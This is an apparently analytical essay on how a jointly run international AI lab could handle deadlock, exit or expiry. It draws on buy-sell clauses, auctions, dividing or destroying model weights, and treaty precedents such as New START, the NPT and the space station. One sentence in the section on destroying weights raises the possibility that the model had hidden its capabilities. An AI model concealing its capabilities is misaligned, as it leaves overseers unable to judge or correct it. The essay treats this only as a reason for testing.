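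Home courts could make matters worse. The Hangzhou arbitrators ruled for Wahaha within six months, while the Stockholm ruling for Danone came too late to have any effect. Foreign arbitration can be quick and effective, as in the Rosneft dispute, but there BP was willing to obey the tribunal. The Hangzhou ruling may have been fair, since Danone's trademark licence did have a legal problem, but a member that expects bias will not trust even a fair ruling. A lab's charter should therefore keep disputes between members out of the host's courts.

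### What does not carry over

A court can dissolve a company and sell its assets because the company exists under that court's law, but no national court has comparable power over a project that governments run under a treaty. The members could give a tribunal that power in the charter, but the tribunal would still depend on them to hand over the machines and the model weights.

A state may also have nobody to sell its share to. BP and AAR found a buyer that wanted the whole company and had tens of billions of dollars to spend. But A and B might refuse, for security reasons, to let a fourth state buy C's share of a frontier model, and could then offer C very little for it themselves.

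Buying out C, even at a good price, would settle the dispute only if C were holding out for better terms. If C feared that the model was dangerous, the buyout would end its veto and let A and B finish the training run.

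## Would a buy-sell clause work for a jointly owned AI model?

If C wants to leave the lab and can sell only to A and B, they can offer it almost nothing. A buy-sell clause, also called a shotgun clause, discourages low offers because an owner that names a low price may have to sell at that price. Such clauses can set a fair price for half a company, but they work poorly for a frontier model, mainly because the seller could keep a copy.

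### How the owners set a price

The usual clause is for two owners, so suppose that A and B are the lab's only members and own half each. Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotguns and Deadlocks*, quote a typical clause from an American financial firm. It works like this:

1. One owner sends the other a notice that names a price.
2. The other owner has 30 days to choose between buying the first owner's share and selling its own, both at that price.
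3. The buyer pays and becomes the sole owner.

Suppose the whole model is worth 100 points to A and 60 to B, and each knows the other's figure. A names a price of 30 for a half share. B can sell its half for 30, or buy A's half and end up with 60 − 30, which is also 30. If B sells, A ends up with 100 − 30 = 70, and the model goes to the owner that values it more. If A had named only 20, B would have bought A's half and left A with 20. This risk "keeps the first mover honest", according to an American judge quoted by Landeo and Spier.

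The owners can also use sealed bids:

1. Each owner writes down a price for a half share without seeing the other's bid.
2. They open the bids together, and the higher bidder buys.
3. The buyer pays its own bid, the other owner's bid or something in between, as the charter provides.

Suppose the buyer pays its own bid, and each owner knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Under a formula in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987), each should bid a third of what the whole model is worth to it. A bids 33.3 and B bids 20, so A buys. Sealed bids also work for three equal owners. A would then pay 25 to each of the other two, leaving it with a net gain of 50 from the model.

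Cramton and colleagues proved that equal owners can always use an auction to transfer the asset to whichever of them values it most, assuming, among other things, that the owners can afford to pay. Unequal shares are harder, because an auction that treats everyone alike is a bad deal for a large owner. In the two-owner example, such an auction works only if the larger share is at most 57.7%. A more complicated auction, which compensates large owners before the bidding, raises the limit to 79%.

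Under Forethought's plan, the United States would initially hold 77.6% of the founders' equity. If the other eight founders had equal shares and the same assumptions held, the complicated auction would work, but only narrowly. The simple auction would work only if every founder held less than about 13%.

### When an owner cannot raise the money

Now suppose A still values the model at 100 but can raise only 20. B names a price of 21. A would buy at that price but can't, so it has to sell. B ends up with 60 − 21 = 39 instead of 30, and the model goes to the owner that values it less.

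A loan would protect A. If B named 21 and A could borrow the money, A would buy, and B would be left with 21. Landeo and Spier report that contracts often allow 30 to 60 days to arrange financing, and that some let the buyer pay over time. A Canadian fund specialises in lending to owners who receive such an offer. In one Canadian case, the court gave the buyer 90 days to find the money and ordered a sale on the open market if the buyer could not.

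These remedies would be harder to use in a joint AI lab. A government might need its parliament's approval to spend billions, and a bank may not lend against a model it cannot inspect or sell. If A paid in instalments, B would have to hand over its share long before it knew whether A would keep paying.

### Who should name the price

In the first example, B would have done better if it had named the price. It could have named 49, and A would have bought, because half the model was worth 50 to A. B would then have had 49 instead of 30.

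When neither owner knows what the model is worth to the other, the advantage switches from the owner who names the price to the one who chooses whether to buy or sell at it. The asset can also go to the owner who values it less. Van Essen and Wooders (2024), in *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose*, attribute both results to McAfee's *Amicable divorce* (1992). They calculate that if values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best price to name for a half share is 12.5 plus a quarter of what the whole asset is worth to the owner naming it.

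Suppose the model is worth 100 to A and 80 to B. A names a price of 37.5 for a half share, hoping to buy cheaply. Half the model is worth 40 to B, so B buys, even though A values the model more. If B had named the price, it would have chosen 32.5 and A would have bought. On average, the owners lose 6.25% of what they could gain from an ideal break-up when they use the clause.

The owners could avoid this loss by bidding for the right to choose whether to buy or sell. *Efficient partnership dissolution under buy-sell clauses* (de Frutos and Kittsteiner, 2004) models an auction in which both owners raise their bids until one drops out. The owner who drops out is paid the last bid and must name the price. Owners who place an unusually high or low value on the asset gain most from choosing, so the one with the more typical value drops out first. De Frutos and Kittsteiner prove that the asset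 then goes to the owner who values it more.

They give a real example of owners negotiating over these roles. Comcast UK and Telewest each owned half of a London cable company, and in 1998 they agreed that Comcast would name the price. A year later Comcast proposed about £428 million, and Telewest bought Comcast's half.

Van Essen and Wooders suggest a simpler remedy. Each owner writes down a price before a random draw decides whose price is used, and the owner with the higher price buys. In the example with values of 100 and 80, A would write 41.7 and B would write 35, so A would buy at whichever price the draw selected.

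One owner may also know much more than the other about what the asset is worth. Landeo and Spier studied this situation with 62 students in four sessions. Pairs of students owned a business that would be worth either 250 or 500 once one of them bought it. The lower value was three times as likely, and only one student in each pair knew which value applied. In some sessions the informed student had to name the price, and in others the uninformed one did.

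| Who named the price | Equal splits when the business was worth 250 | Equal splits when it was worth 500 | Uninformed owner's average payoff when it was worth 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed owner | 60% | 40% | 258 |
| Uninformed owner | 82% | 7% | 139 |

Uninformed students usually named a price of 125, which was fair if the business was worth 250. If it was worth 500, their partners bought them out and kept most of the value. When informed students named the price, the uninformed ones got about half on average, although many splits were unequal.

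These results suggest that the state hosting the lab should name the price, since its officials would probably know the most about the model. But the host might also be able to do more with the model, which is a reason to have another member state name the price instead. In another of Landeo and Spier's examples, a company is worth 500 to the abler owner and 400 to the other, and both know this. If the abler owner names the price, it can buy the other half for 201 and keep 299. If the less able owner names the price, it can sell its half for 249.

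Landeo and Spier acknowledge that the two rules may conflict. A lab could reduce the conflict by giving both states all the test results and accounts from the start and then letting the less able state name the price.

### Why owners rarely use the clause

Even a well-designed clause may go unused. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) cites a survey of American real estate investment trusts. All 33 respondents had such clauses, but 82% said they rarely or never used them.

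Brooks and colleagues illustrate this with an asset that is worth nothing while two owners share it but $2 to either one alone. An owner that uses the clause does best by naming a price of $1, which splits the gain equally. If it instead simply offers to buy the other's share for a penny, it can keep nearly all of the gain, because the other owner gets nothing by refusing.

They tested this with 116 students, who could make a simple offer to buy, a simple offer to sell, or a buy-sell offer. Between 62% and 94% of the offers were simple ones, depending on the value of the business and who knew it. Unlike buy-sell offers, simple offers could fail. When both students knew the value, about 15% of pairs remained joint owners, which was worse for the pair as a whole. That share rose to 51% when the value was high and the student making the offer did not know it.

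The survey does not show whether the trusts preferred simple offers or just had few disputes. The clause may also be useful even if no owner invokes it. Bauch and Riedel (2022), in *The Texas Shoot Out under Knightian Uncertainty*, argue that the clause can deter owners from breaking up too early, because neither can assign probabilities to what the business is worth to the other.

A lab's charter could make the clause compulsory after, say, 30 days of deadlock, so that no member could use continued deadlock as a threat. But a rich member that expected to win the model could then cause a deadlock on purpose. The joint lab would also become a national one, whichever member won.

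### If the seller keeps a copy

The theory assumes that a seller gives up what it sells. That assumption can fail even for ordinary companies. In an American case that Landeo and Spier describe, one owner and his children held all the know-how and threatened to leave and compete if the other owner took control. The seller of a stake in an AI model could keep a copy of the model as well as the know-how.

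Suppose the model is worth 100 to A if nobody else has a copy, but only 70 if B has one. A copy is worth 40 to B. If B sells its share to A for 30 and secretly keeps the weights, B ends up with 30 + 40 = 70 and A with 70 − 30 = 40.

The clause fails if each state expects the other to keep a copy of the model after selling. If the model is worth 70 to A and 40 to B, then at a price of p, A would have 70 − p if it bought and 70 + p if it sold, because it would have the model either way. B would have 40 − p or 40 + p. Both would rather sell at any price above zero, so whichever state named a price would be paying for a model it already had.

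Dividing the encryption keys, as Forethought proposes, could stop any one state from taking a complete copy of the stored weights, but only if the keys were in place before the first run. Even then, researchers would remember how they had trained the model.

### A price that soon goes out of date

A frontier model may lose value during a 60-day wait, while a restaurant would probably be worth about the same. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the computation needed to produce an equally good model falls by about 25% in 60 days. If efficiency only doubles each year, the computation needed falls by about 11%.

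B, the owner that chooses whether to buy or sell at A's price, could wait until the last day, then buy if the model had passed its latest tests or sell if a rival had released a better one. A would expect this and name a more cautious price. A deadline of two or three days would solve that problem, but it would leave a poorer state no time to raise money.

Landeo and Spier mention another safeguard, a clause that pays the seller extra if the buyer later resells the company at a higher price. A lab could instead give the seller part of the model's income for a year or two. But a share of income would not cover military or intelligence uses, which might be very valuable to a government but earn no income.

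Cramton and colleagues also assume that each owner's value is independent of the other's. In a lab, both values would depend on the same uncertain facts, such as how capable the model is and how soon competitors will match it. Moldovanu surveys research on such cases in *How to Dissolve a Partnership* and finds that unequal information is a major obstacle to an efficient break-up. Sealed bids do not remove this obstacle. Li (2009) shows in *Partnership Dissolution and Proprietary Information* that they favour the informed partner at the other's expense.

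### When only one side can buy

The clause protects B from a low price only if buying is a realistic option for B. Suppose the data centre is in A. B could become the legal owner and still depend on A's police, power grid and visa office. If B expected the model to be worth only 10 points to it under those conditions, A could name a price of 5 and B would sell.

National security law could have a similar effect. If A's law barred foreigners from owning the weights outright, B could not buy at any price. A could name a price of 1 and B would have to sell, just as a partner with no money would have to sell to a rich owner. The charter could let a state name a price only after it had obtained every permit needed to sell, but A's government could still revoke those permits if B chose to buy.

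A member might also refuse to complete the sale. In a Wisconsin case that Landeo and Spier cite, one of two brothers who owned a property company offered to buy the other's share for almost three times its value, then refused to pay when his brother agreed to sell. A court eventually ordered him to sell his own share at market value, but no court could easily force a government to sell.

### What the price leaves out

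An auction gives the model to the highest bidder, which may be the state least worried about the danger. Suppose states A and C both expect a model to earn 100 points, but A expects no accidents, while C expects to lose 50 points to them. A will outbid C even if C is right. People in other countries could suffer from the same accidents but can't bid.

C could try to buy the model and lock it away. Suppose C expects 40 points of harm if A owns the model, and no benefit from owning a locked-away model itself. At a price of p, C would end up with p − 40 if it sold and −p if it bought, so it would buy only if the price were below 20. A could set the price at 21, and C would sell, even though 21 points would cover only about half of the harm it feared.

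For a similar reason, an American court refused to hold an owner to an exit clause. Matt Haley and Greg Talcott jointly owned the land under a restaurant and had both personally guaranteed the $720,000 loan that paid for it. As Landeo and Spier recount, their exit clause would have ended Haley's ownership without releasing him from the guarantee. The court ordered a sale of the land instead. C's problem would be worse, because no sale could release it from the danger of an accident.

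### Selling the income but not the weights

A buy-sell clause might work better if the members used it only to buy out each other's rights to the model's future income. The weights would stay under joint custody, with divided keys, and every state would keep its vote on safety.

Suppose A and C each own half of next year's licence fees. A expects the fees to total $600 million, and C expects $400 million. C names a price of $250 million for a half share. A buys C's half because it expects that half to bring in $300 million. C gets $50 million more than it expected its half to earn.

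Selling rights to the model's income would avoid several of the problems with selling the model itself. Only one state can collect each dollar of income, even if both have the same weights. No secret files or machines would cross a border, so security law would be less likely to prevent the sale. If the rights lasted only a year, their value would be easier to estimate, and a poor state would need less money to buy them.

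The states could trade computing time in the same way. If A used an hour on a machine, C could not use that hour. But the hours would be worth little to C if the machines were in A and A could cut off access. C also might not want to sell its hours to A without a limit on what A could train with them.

Selling income would help with disputes about money, but it might make safety disputes harder to resolve. Once C had sold its income, it would lose no money by blocking the model, and it could ask A for a second payment in return for its consent. The members could reduce this risk by letting each state sell only part of its income, or by refunding the buyer if the model stayed unused. They would still have to decide whether the model was safe. The arrangement also depends on joint custody, so it would do little for states that no longer trusted one another to guard the weights.

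### A copy each, sealed storage or destruction

Members that cannot agree on a sale could divide the weights, lock them away or destroy them.

| | A copy each | Sealed storage | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model afterwards? | Every member | Nobody, until enough members agree | Nobody |
| Can the members reverse it? | No, unless everyone gives up its copies | Yes | Only by training the model again |
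| What must they be able to trust? | Every member's security | That nobody kept a copy | That nobody kept a copy |
| Who is likely to object? | A member that fears the model | A member that wants to use it soon | A member that wants its money's worth |

Giving each member a copy is the easiest option to carry out. Nobody has to name a price or find the money to buy, and nobody gains by hiding an extra copy. It may also produce the most income. In the example where B secretly kept the weights, the two copies were worth 70 + 40 = 110 points, compared with 100 for a single owner. But a state with more computing power would get more use from its copy, because it could run it for more people and train it further.

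The risk of theft would also grow. If each of three states had a 5% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. On day 45 of the running example, C would give up its veto in return for a file it did not want to use.

Sealed storage would suit C better, and it would let the members decide later what to do with the model. They could encrypt the checkpoint, divide the keys and delete the working copies. But someone would have to pay for the guards, and the members could deadlock again over whether to open the store. The stored model would also matter less each year, as other labs learned to match it with less computation.

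Destroying the weights would save the cost of guarding them, but C might gain less than it hoped. A and B would still have the code, the data and researchers who had done the training before. With enough machines, they could recreate the day-45 checkpoint in another 45 days, for about $1.4 billion or less. Destruction would also erase the best evidence about whether the model had hidden its capabilities, so C might want to finish its tests first.

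Hidden copies would be hard to rule out whether the members store the weights or destroy them. Inspectors can watch engineers wipe a disk, but they can't tell from that whether someone copied it a month earlier. Records of every transfer since training began would help, if the members had agreed to keep them and trusted the record-keeper.

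## What happens when an agreement expires and members cannot agree to renew it?

A joint AI lab could also close because its charter expires. A sunset clause ends a rule or an agreement on a set date unless the members renew it. If the lab's charter has one and the members can't agree on the terms of renewal, the lab closes on that date, even if every member wanted it to continue in some form.

Drafters can also reverse the default, so that an agreement continues until a member ends it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers, was to last until at least the end of 1936, and then until two years after any party gave notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for all five powers on the earliest possible date. Such a clause offers little protection if one member can end the agreement for everyone.

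A third option is a conference that has to choose between outcomes listed in the treaty.

| Clause | What happens if members can't agree | Who gains from a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry unless renewed | The agreement ends | Members that want to be free of it |
| Continuation unless ended | The agreement stays in force | Members that like the present terms |
| A conference must choose | It depends on the list of options and on any fallback | Members that prefer the fallback |

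A charter that doesn't mention its duration normally stays in force. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state cannot leave a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

### Why founders might want an end date

An end date makes an agreement easier to join, because a government that fears a bad bargain knows when it will stop being bound. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) originally had a 25-year term for this reason. The American and Soviet drafts of 1967 would have lasted indefinitely, but Italy and other industrial countries without nuclear weapons did not want to give up the option of acquiring them forever.

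A deadline also makes members reconsider old rules. A fixed cap on computation becomes looser as training methods improve, and under a continuation clause, a member that liked this could refuse to tighten the cap. Under an expiry clause, the same refusal would let the whole cap lapse, so that member would have a reason to compromise if it wanted any limit at all.

The main objection to expiry dates is that each one gives a holdout another chance to block renewal or demand concessions. Suppose a charter needs unanimous renewal every six months, and each renewal has a 5% chance of failing. Over ten renewals, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The founders could schedule fewer renewals, but each would then matter more, and a holdout could probably demand more.

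Members can also prepare for the agreement to expire. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse could spend the last months getting ready for larger projects. Under a lab agreement, A could buy chips, collect data and test its code without breaking the limit, then start a national training run the morning after it lapses. Finke also expects interest groups to concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision.

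### New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired before either side was ready. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Article XIV of the *New START Treaty* set a term of ten years and allowed an extension of "no more than five years" if both sides agreed.

The United States and Russia agreed to extend New START on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) notes that the treaty allowed no further extension. To keep binding limits after February 2026, the two governments would have had to ratify an amendment or a new treaty.

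In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, and the United States followed. Inspections and data exchanges stopped, although both governments signalled that they would respect the treaty's limits. The US State Department could no longer confirm that Russia was doing so. According to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, the department concluded that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly at times. The suspension left the limits in place for almost three years without inspections.

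Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired. The offer did not include verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement. Asked whether the two sides had a temporary agreement, the White House press secretary answered "Not to my knowledge" (TWZ, 2026, *What the sunset of key U.S.-Russia nuclear deal could mean*).

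Trump wants a new treaty instead. The US government has since rejected the Russian offer and called New START a "bad deal". It also wants any future deal to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, which makes agreement harder to reach. Within days of the expiry, the US Navy began putting more missiles on some submarines, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). That report alone doesn't show whether the United States has gone above the old totals.

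Russia's foreign minister said in February that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did, and Putin is due to reconsider in 2027. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia still appeared to be below the limits in the spring. In October 2026 Russia saw no basis for resuming strategic stability talks with the United States, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). A month later Trump, Putin and Xi announced a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps toward limits (Arms Control Today, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

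So the end of the treaty has not yet led to a rapid build-up, at least on the Russian side. This may be partly because missile forces change slowly. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60%. Arming the bombers would take hours or days, but fully loading the submarines could take months, and changing the warheads on every land-based missile could take years. Each government therefore has some time to notice the other's build-up and respond. By contrast, a state with enough chips could start a previously forbidden training run on the day a limit expired and finish it within a few months, and its former partners might not notice unless they still had inspectors in its data centres.

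### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT set a date for a decision rather than a simple expiry date. Article X.2 required the members to meet 25 years after the treaty took effect and choose, by a majority of all the parties, between continuing it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. They could not vote to end the treaty at once, although a single short extension would have set a final date.

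The conference opened in New York in April 1995. The treaty had 178 parties, so an option needed 90 votes to pass. Canada proposed extending the treaty indefinitely, and more than 100 states sponsored the proposal. Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries preferred a series of 25-year periods. They wanted to keep some leverage over the five recognised nuclear powers, which had promised to pursue disarmament and still had thousands of warheads.

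Canada's side could have won a vote, but holding one would have put dozens of governments on record against a treaty that works best with nearly universal support. The members also couldn't agree on whether to vote openly or in secret. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, instead negotiated a package with a smaller group of delegations, and the conference adopted it without a vote on 11 May. The text on extension stated that the treaty would continue indefinitely because a majority existed for this. Opponents could let the text pass without endorsing it, and several of them criticised it in speeches afterwards.

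In return for the extension, the members agreed to hold a review conference every five years, with more thorough preparation. They also adopted goals, including a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons, and determined efforts to reduce arsenals. For the Arab states, which were worried about Israel's nuclear weapons, the conference adopted a resolution sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia that called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

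The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but most of the goals set when it was extended indefinitely in 1995 have not been met. Governments finished the text of the test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect. They have not negotiated a treaty on fissile material for weapons, and the Middle East still has no zone free of nuclear weapons. The non-nuclear states can complain at every review, but since 1995 they have not been able to threaten to let the treaty expire. Keeping the deadline might not have gained them more, because the treaty also protects them from their neighbours and few would have wanted it to end.

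If C had a similar chance to bargain over the lab's renewal, it should get what it wants before agreeing to an indefinite term. Access for its inspectors, granted on the day of the vote, would be worth more than a promise to negotiate it later.

The choice at the NPT conference also worked because one option already had a majority. Suppose the lab's charter lets members keep the present limits, tighten them or loosen them. If A, B and C each prefer a different option and none changes its vote, no option has more than one vote. The members could deadlock even with closure off the list, so the charter, unlike Article X.2, would still need to say which option applies if the conference fails.

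### The International Space Station

The 1998 agreement between the International Space Station's partners has no end date, so the partners don't need to agree to renew it. Any of them can leave with a year's notice, and each government decides how long it will pay. NASA announced in April 2023 that the United States, Japan, Canada and the participating European countries had committed to operating the station until 2030, and Russia until 2028.

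Partners can change these commitments. In July 2022 the head of Russia's space agency said that Russia would leave the International Space Station "after 2024", which alarmed its partners, but the Russian government later approved the extension to 2028. Separate dates let each partner make its own budget decision without asking the others to vote. But the earliest date may in practice apply to everyone, because the partners need one another's equipment.

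Neither the United States nor Russia could simply detach its half of the station and leave. The American side supplies much of the station's electricity, including power for the Russian side, and has the large gyroscopes that normally keep the station pointing the right way. The Russian side has thrusters that help control the station and raise its orbit, which slowly decays because of drag from the upper atmosphere. Engineers did not design the station to be taken apart in orbit, and separating modules that have spent decades in space would be difficult and risky.

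This dependence probably helped the partnership survive the war in Ukraine, though prestige and the crews' safety gave both governments other reasons to stay. The dependence is also weakening, because American cargo ships can now raise the station's orbit, and in 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build a vehicle that will push the retired station down into the ocean.

A joint AI lab could make its members somewhat dependent on each other, as the partners in a space station are. One member might host the machines, another supply the chips, and a third hold part of the encryption key, so that a member that left would take little it could use alone. But the members would have to maintain this dependence, because any member with a full copy of the model weights and enough machines to run them would no longer need the others. A space station module, by contrast, would still need power and a way to stay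 in orbit after its owner withdrew.

### The frozen Russian assets

The European Union changed its default before a deadline arrived. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU froze the Russian central bank's reserves under sanctions that all 27 governments had to renew every six months. If one refused, the sanctions would lapse and Russia could ask for its money back.

By late 2025 the EU was considering using frozen Russian assets to back a loan to Ukraine, and the fear of a veto became more pressing (Mayer Brown, 2025). About €210 billion was at stake, and Hungary or Slovakia might have used a veto (The Kyiv Independent, *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets, moving closer to financial lifeline for Ukraine*, 2025).

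On 12 December the member governments adopted the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), a new freeze that does not need renewing. They based it on Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population).

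| | Sanctions renewed every six months | Freeze under Article 122 |
|---|---|---|
| Default outcome | The freeze ends | The freeze continues |
| Enough to end it | One government's refusal to renew | 15 governments with 65% of the population |
| Enough to keep it | All 27 governments | 13 governments, or any four with more than 35% of the population |

Before the change, Hungary could have ended the freeze alone. It would now need at least 14 other governments to join it.

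The new legal basis may not survive a challenge. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the measure is still mainly foreign policy, for which the treaties require unanimity, and that the EU exceeded its powers. If a court agreed, the ruling could also affect the EU's €90 billion loan to Ukraine, which relies on the frozen assets as security. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, describes the decision as a risky legal workaround.

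Members of a joint lab might try something similar. Suppose the permission to train expires every six months unless all three states renew it, but the charter also lets two of them take "urgent measures" to protect the lab. If C refused to renew, A and B could declare that idle machines and departing staff were an emergency, and extend the permission by two votes to one. C's veto would work only if the emergency clause were read narrowly enough to rule this out. To preserve the veto, the founders should state that emergency powers can be used to pause training but not to prolong it.

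### The krill rule that lapsed

Members of the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources, which decides by consensus, failed to renew one rule on krill fishing in the Southern Ocean while a related rule stayed in force. Krill are small crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat. The rule still in force limits the catch in the main fishing region to 620,000 tonnes a season. The rule that lapsed had, from 2009, spread that catch across four areas so that the fleet could not take it all from one place. It set a limit of 155,000 tonnes for the area around the Antarctic Peninsula, where many of those animals feed.

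The members had to renew the second rule periodically. In October 2024 they could not agree to renew it, partly because they were also negotiating over larger catches and a protected area near the peninsula. The rule lapsed, but the total limit stayed in force.

The effects appeared within one season. By the end of June 2025, boats had caught nearly 60% more in one heavily fished area than in the whole previous season. The total catch then reached 620,000 tonnes for the first time, and the fishery closed at the start of August, about four months early. The commission met again that October but failed to restore the rule.

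The total limit stayed in force because it has the opposite default. The commission has approved a catch of 5.61 million tonnes, but boats may not exceed 620,000 tonnes until the members agree on how to divide the larger amount among smaller areas. Countries that want to catch more in total therefore need an agreement, whereas the deadlock alone allowed them to fish more heavily around the peninsula.

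One of a lab's safety rules could likewise expire while a related rule stays in force. For example, a lab might have a permanent cap on the total computation used for training each year, and a temporary rule that no single run may use more than a quarter of the cap. If the temporary rule lapsed, A could put the whole year's computation into one run and produce a far more capable model without exceeding the cap. Founders who link two limits should give them the same end date, or provide that the looser one falls when the stricter one expires.

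### Intelsat's interim agreement

The satellite organisation Intelsat avoided a gap between its first agreement and the next because the first was required to stay in effect until its replacement took over. The founders signed these interim terms in 1964 and promised to negotiate permanent ones. They aimed to have the permanent terms in force by the start of 1970, but missed that date by three years.

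The negotiations were slow even though they followed a schedule. Intelsat's governing committee reported on the alternatives in December 1968, and the first conference opened in February 1969, according to Forethought. The members settled the text in May 1971 and began signing that August. Two thirds had signed by December 1972, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. If the old agreements had expired on 1 January 1970, Intelsat would have lost its legal basis less than a year into the talks, just after its satellites achieved global coverage.

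The delay suited the United States because, under the interim terms, it always had more than half of the votes and the American company COMSAT managed the satellites. The permanent terms capped its share of the votes at 40% and transferred management to Intelsat by 1979. The United States could have prolonged the delay, because the new agreements needed the support of members with at least two thirds of the financial shares, but it accepted the permanent terms anyway. Forethought explains that the Americans had expected from the beginning to give up some control eventually, in exchange for a quick and favourable start. They also wanted other countries to use the system, and each country needed its own ground stations to do so.

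Forethought's draft treaty has no rule for a missed deadline, and Intelsat's clause would fill that gap. The lab's security rules would stay in force, but the United States would also keep its 52% of the votes until the talks ended. Intelsat's three-year delay did little harm when members were seeking a larger say over telephone and television links. If the lab's deadline came five years after it had built AGI, a delay that long could let the United States decide, largely on its own, what to train next while the other members were still bargaining.

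## Does a long deadlock drive members back to national programmes?

A member that loses patience with a deadlock can leave before the lab's charter expires and build its own model. Whether it does depends on how quickly the deadlock reduces the value of staying and how good its alternative is.

### When leaving becomes worth more than staying

Suppose a joint project is worth 100 points to a member but loses 5% of its remaining value in each month of deadlock, and leaving is worth 60. The member leaves in the first month *t* for which

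100 × (1 − r)ᵗ < L

where r is the monthly loss and L is what leaving is worth. After ten months the project is worth 59.9 points, so the member goes. If the project loses 10% a month, the member goes after five months.

| Value of leaving | Leaves after, at 2% a month | At 5% a month | At 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 points | 12 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 60 points | 26 months | 10 months | 5 months |
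| 40 points | 46 months | 18 months | 9 months |

A member may stay longer if it hopes for a deal. Suppose that in month ten it sees a 20% chance that a deal next month will restore the project to 90 points. Waiting is then worth 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66 points, which is more than leaving at once is worth. If the value of leaving also falls by 5% each month, perhaps because rivals elsewhere keep improving, leaving never becomes the better option.

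The formula also helps to identify when a deadlock is only an excuse for leaving, which is the case if leaving was already worth more than 100 points to the member. The deadlock is the cause if the member would have stayed if the others had reached a decision it could accept.

### Britain's bomb

During the Second World War, the United States, Britain and Canada supervised their joint work on the atomic bomb through a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian. In November 1945 their leaders signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" after the war. Britain thought this entitled it to American help in building its own plants. The Americans disagreed, and the committee could not settle the matter in April 1946. President Truman then told Prime Minister Attlee that the memorandum did not oblige the United States to help.

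Congress ended the argument with the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It prohibited sharing most nuclear information with any other country, including Britain and Canada, the two wartime partners. Most members of Congress didn't know what Roosevelt had promised Churchill. On 8 January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb.

The American refusal did not create Britain's wish for its own programme, although the dates fit the claim that a blocked partnership drives members to start one. British ministers had approved a reactor for making plutonium in December 1945, months before the committee failed. They wanted a bomb partly for status and partly to avoid depending on the United States. The refusal probably made the British programme slower and more expensive, and it removed the best argument against having one. It also differed from a slow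 deadlock, since a single law destroyed most of the partnership's value to Britain.

Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, almost six years after deciding to build one. Its scientists had worked on bomb design at Los Alamos, but the Americans had kept them out of the plutonium plants at Hanford, so Britain had to work out much of the production process itself. The two countries resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

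### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season, and promised to review the decision by 1990. Changing a catch limit takes three quarters of the votes cast, so the moratorium has been as hard to lift as it was to adopt. In 2006 the commission voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but the catch limits stayed at zero.

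Japan stayed for more than three decades. Its objection to the moratorium exempted it, but it withdrew the objection under American pressure over fishing rights. It then hunted under a clause that allows members to kill whales for research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify, and Japan started a redesigned one the following year. In September 2018 the commission voted 41 to 27 against Japan's plan to allow some commercial whaling. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day, only in its own waters.

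The moratorium caused Japan's exit, since Japan wanted a catch limit and would probably have stayed if it had got one. But by 2018 it would have lost even under a simple majority. It got 27 of the 68 votes cast, and the three-quarters rule required 51.

Japan delayed leaving largely because the research clause let it keep hunting whales, so membership lost little of its value. Norway has not left, because its objection to the moratorium lets it hunt commercially as a member. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium.

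### The seabed mining code

The International Seabed Authority governs mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The member states on its Council must adopt the mining rules by consensus, and they still have not finished them. In 2021 Nauru tried to force a decision by invoking a clause that gave the Council two years to complete the rules. If the Council misses that deadline and a company has applied to mine, the Council must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan, though lawyers disagree about whether it could still refuse. The Council missed the deadline in July 2023.

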